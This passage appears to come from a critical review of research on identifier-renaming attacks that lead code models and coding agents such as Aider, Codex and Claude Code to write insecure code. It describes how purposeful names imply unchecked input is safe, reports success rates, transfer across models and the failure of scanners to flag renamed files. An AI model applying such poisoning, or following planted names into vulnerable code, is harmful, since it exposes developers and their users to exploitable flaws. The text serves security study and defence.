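To show that the changes were subtle, Štorek and colleagues report the number of names changed, the number of places where those names occur, and the CodeBLEU similarity score. The averages for successful attacks were 1 to 3.5 names in about 1 to 8 places, with CodeBLEU between 94.7 and 99.7 out of 100.

None of the three scores depends much on what the new name means. In one of their examples, a function writes results to a temporary file. The attack renamed its parameter from `results` to `adapter_mode`, although nothing in the function is a mode or an adapter. The parameter was still named `results` in the comment above the code. In another, `get_welcome_message` became `configuredtargets`. Each attack changed only one name, so both score almost perfectly, and a sensible synonym in the same places would have scored about the same.

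A reviewer who saw either change in a list of edits would probably ask about it. Version-control tools show the old and new lines side by side, much like the highlighted pairs in the rating studies. A developer whose large project contained the function might never notice the change.

Štorek and colleagues' own figures give another reason for doubt. They also ran ALERT and MHM on the C functions from FFmpeg and Qemu, the source of the programs in Yang and colleagues' rating study. On all three victim models, MHM changed slightly fewer names than ALERT, in fewer places, and had a higher CodeBLEU score. By these measures MHM is the more natural attack, but Yang and colleagues' raters scored its names about two points out of five lower than ALERT's. Mu and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between CodeBLEU and human scores.

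Neither Štorek and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues asked developers to judge the renamed files. Chang and colleagues also do not report automatic measures of naturalness or how many names they changed in a typical file. They checked by hand that only identifiers had changed, but this check did not assess whether the new names looked natural.

### Names that suggest an insecure choice

XOXO takes unrelated names and keeps whichever ones cause an error. Chang and colleagues instead choose names that suggest the project's accepted practice is to write the missing code in an insecure way, for example by implying that some input is already trustworthy. The file contains no instructions to the agent and no insecure statements.

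To prepare the test, the researchers ran two security scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, on Python files from popular GitHub projects to find four kinds of weakness. They deleted the flagged lines, leaving gaps for an agent to fill. This gave 200 files, 50 for each kind of weakness, from 31 projects. An agent then completed each unchanged file ten times, and the researchers kept the file only if the scanners never found the weakness in question.

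They compared three ways of renaming the remaining files, using six agent frameworks, which are software that gives a language model access to files and tools. Every framework ran the same open-weight model, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the finished code had the intended weakness, excluding the few outputs that the scanners could not analyze.

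| Framework | Purposeful names | Random names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 56.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| OpenCode | 30.8 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| mini-swe-agent | 26.7 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Claude Code | 25.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Codex | 24.7 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| OpenHands | 23.4 | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| Average | 31.1 | 11.8 | 6.6 |

Purposeful names did best with all six frameworks, and the result doesn't depend on Aider. Without it, the averages would be 26.1%, 10.2% and 6.3%.

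This reverses the usual order in attacks on classifiers, where random names tended to succeed most often. A classifier has only a few possible answers, so anything that disturbs it enough may flip the prediction. An agent filling a gap could write many different things, only one of which counts as a success here. A purposeful name gives the agent a reason to write that particular weakness, because the surrounding names are some of the best evidence it has about what the missing code should do. A random name may disrupt the agent but gives it no such reason. The attack thus relies on the agent understanding the names and following the project's conventions, which developers normally want.

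The naturalness constraint also limits the attacker less in this setting. ALERT succeeded less often because it had to use plausible names, whereas a NameTrap name has to be readable to have its effect. The names can still be misleading, since they may imply that unchecked data has been checked, and a careful reader might object to that.

### How solid the comparison is

The success rates cover only some of the 200 files. Chang and colleagues kept a renamed file only if an agent had already completed it with the intended weakness in a trial run, then measured how often this happened again. The published percentages are consistent with roughly 8 to 16 files per framework and ten attempts on each file. Chang and colleagues appear to have put random and neutral names into the same files, but they do not describe a trial run for those names, so selection may explain part of the advantage of purposeful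 names. A fairer test would have tried several random renamings of each file and kept those that passed the same trial.

The zero rate for unchanged files also results from selection. A file that leads to the weakness 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten attempts (0.9¹⁰). If the researchers had tested the unchanged files again, some would probably have failed. The 6.6% rate for neutral names is perhaps a better baseline than zero.

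For Aider, the overall rate for random names is 20.0%, but the rates for the four weaknesses imply about 12% if the files were the same as for purposeful names. Correcting this discrepancy would widen the gap between purposeful and random names. With so few files, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, though it would be surprising if purposeful names had come first in all six frameworks by chance alone.

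The comparison with XOXO is much weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues report that XOXO succeeded in only 2.1% of cases on their four weaknesses, but they allowed it 200 queries, while its security attacks in the original study took thousands on average. XOXO was also designed to find any weakness that works, but here it had to produce a specific one.

### Other models

Chang and colleagues tested purposeful names on ten models in three of the frameworks, OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. The models were four sizes of Qwen 3.5, two of Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. None is its maker's strongest model. The team compared purposeful names with random and neutral ones on only one model, so the evidence that the names' meaning causes the effect is limited to that model.

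Counting every attempt, success ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini to 75.0% for Gemma-4-31B, both in OpenCode, and averaged 22.3%. The framework made a large difference, as Gemma-4-31B's rate was 30.0% in Claude Code and 11.8% in Codex. However, the 75.0% appears to come from only four files. In total, 296 renamed files qualified, about 5% of the 6,000 possible combinations of file, model and framework. Chang and colleagues do not report how many of the others dropped out because the unchanged file already led to insecure code and how many because renaming failed. Only the second number would show how often the attack does not work at all, since developers in the first group of cases would still get insecure code.

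An attacker usually doesn't know which model the victim uses, so the researchers also tested files prepared with one model on the others. For one of the four weaknesses, the files led to at least one insecure completion in 171 of 261 pairs of models. Some files were more effective on the new model than on the one they were made for.

These transfer results may depend a good deal on the receiving model. Chang and colleagues screened the unchanged files with the model that prepared the attack, but describe no such screening with the model that received the file. The results for cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, suggest that this matters. In OpenCode, no file for this weakness passed the screening with DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet when given files prepared with other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the weakness in 90% to 100%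 of attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40% to 100%. One explanation is that both models often write the weakness with the original names too, which would be why no files passed their screening.

When the request included a sentence telling the agent to avoid security weaknesses, the average rate fell only slightly, from 22.3% to 19.2%. The rate fell in 13 of the 30 combinations of model and framework and rose in 15.

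For stronger models, the closest evidence concerns insecure code rather than names. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested agents that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents filled gaps in real C and C++ projects in which similar code elsewhere was either more or less secure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. When asked to review their own flawed solutions, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

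So it is plausible that capable agents would also follow insecure conventions suggested by names, especially since Guzmán Lorenzo found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept false names even when its comments described the code correctly. But a nearby insecure function gives an agent a much more direct example to copy than a name does. Nobody has yet tested NameTrap's files on models this capable.

### Scanning the file and scanning the result

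Chang and colleagues ran seven security analyzers on the renamed files before any agent completed them, and none of the analyzers reported the targeted weakness. Four were conventional scanners and three used language models, including GPT-5.4-mini as a security reviewer.

The analyzers were right, because the renamed files contain no such weakness. Bandit and Semgrep were almost certain to give this result, since the researchers had already used them to find and delete the suspicious lines. The result means that a company can't protect itself by scanning third-party code for existing flaws, but it does not show that the names would escape a tool designed to examine names. The researchers did not ask the language models whether each name suited its role, a question Mu and colleagues did ask their judge model.

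The study counted an attack as successful only if at least one of the same two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, gave a warning about the finished code. Both tools are free, and a team that ran them on everything its agents wrote would have received a warning about every successful attack. Chang and colleagues recommend this kind of check. The danger is greatest for teams that skip it or ignore the warnings, and Sun and colleagues note that developers review a shrinking share of the changes their agents make.

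Relying on scanners also makes it hard to tell from the success rates how much actual harm the attacks would do. A scanner may flag outdated encryption or hashing where nothing secret depends on it. Chang and colleagues do not describe testing whether the finished programs worked or could be exploited. XOXO's standard was stricter here, since its code had to pass the functional tests and fail a security test.

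### From the test to a real project

The attack would depend more on chance outside the laboratory. In NameTrap, each file had a gap where a weakness had been, and the agent's task was to fill it. Published code is normally complete, so a real victim would have to ask for a new feature that happened to need the same kind of code, while the assistant could see the renamed file. Sun and colleagues found that existing weaknesses had little effect on new code when that kind of weakness didn't apply to the task, and the same may be true of misleading names.

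Someone also has to adopt the file. An attacker can easily publish many files, but most public code has few users. A renaming accepted into a popular project would reach more people, but it would first have to pass the reviewers whom the attack was supposed to avoid. XOXO also requires the attacker to reproduce the victim's context well enough to search for names in advance. Štorek and colleagues consider this feasible because companies tend to standardize on a few assistants, and their Copilot attack still worked after they moved the variable to another file.

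They also argue that real assistants would be easier to attack than their simulation because real assistants collect more context. That could be true if the additional code gives an attacker more names to change, but it could also dilute the effect of one bad name among thousands of ordinary ones. The simulated prompt also explicitly told the models to imitate the surrounding code, which may have made them easier to attack.

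Both teams ran their experiments only in test environments, and neither reports anyone using renamed identifiers against real users. Such a case would be hard to recognize because the renamed file would pass its tests, the insecure code would look like an ordinary mistake by an assistant, and few development teams record which files their assistant has read.
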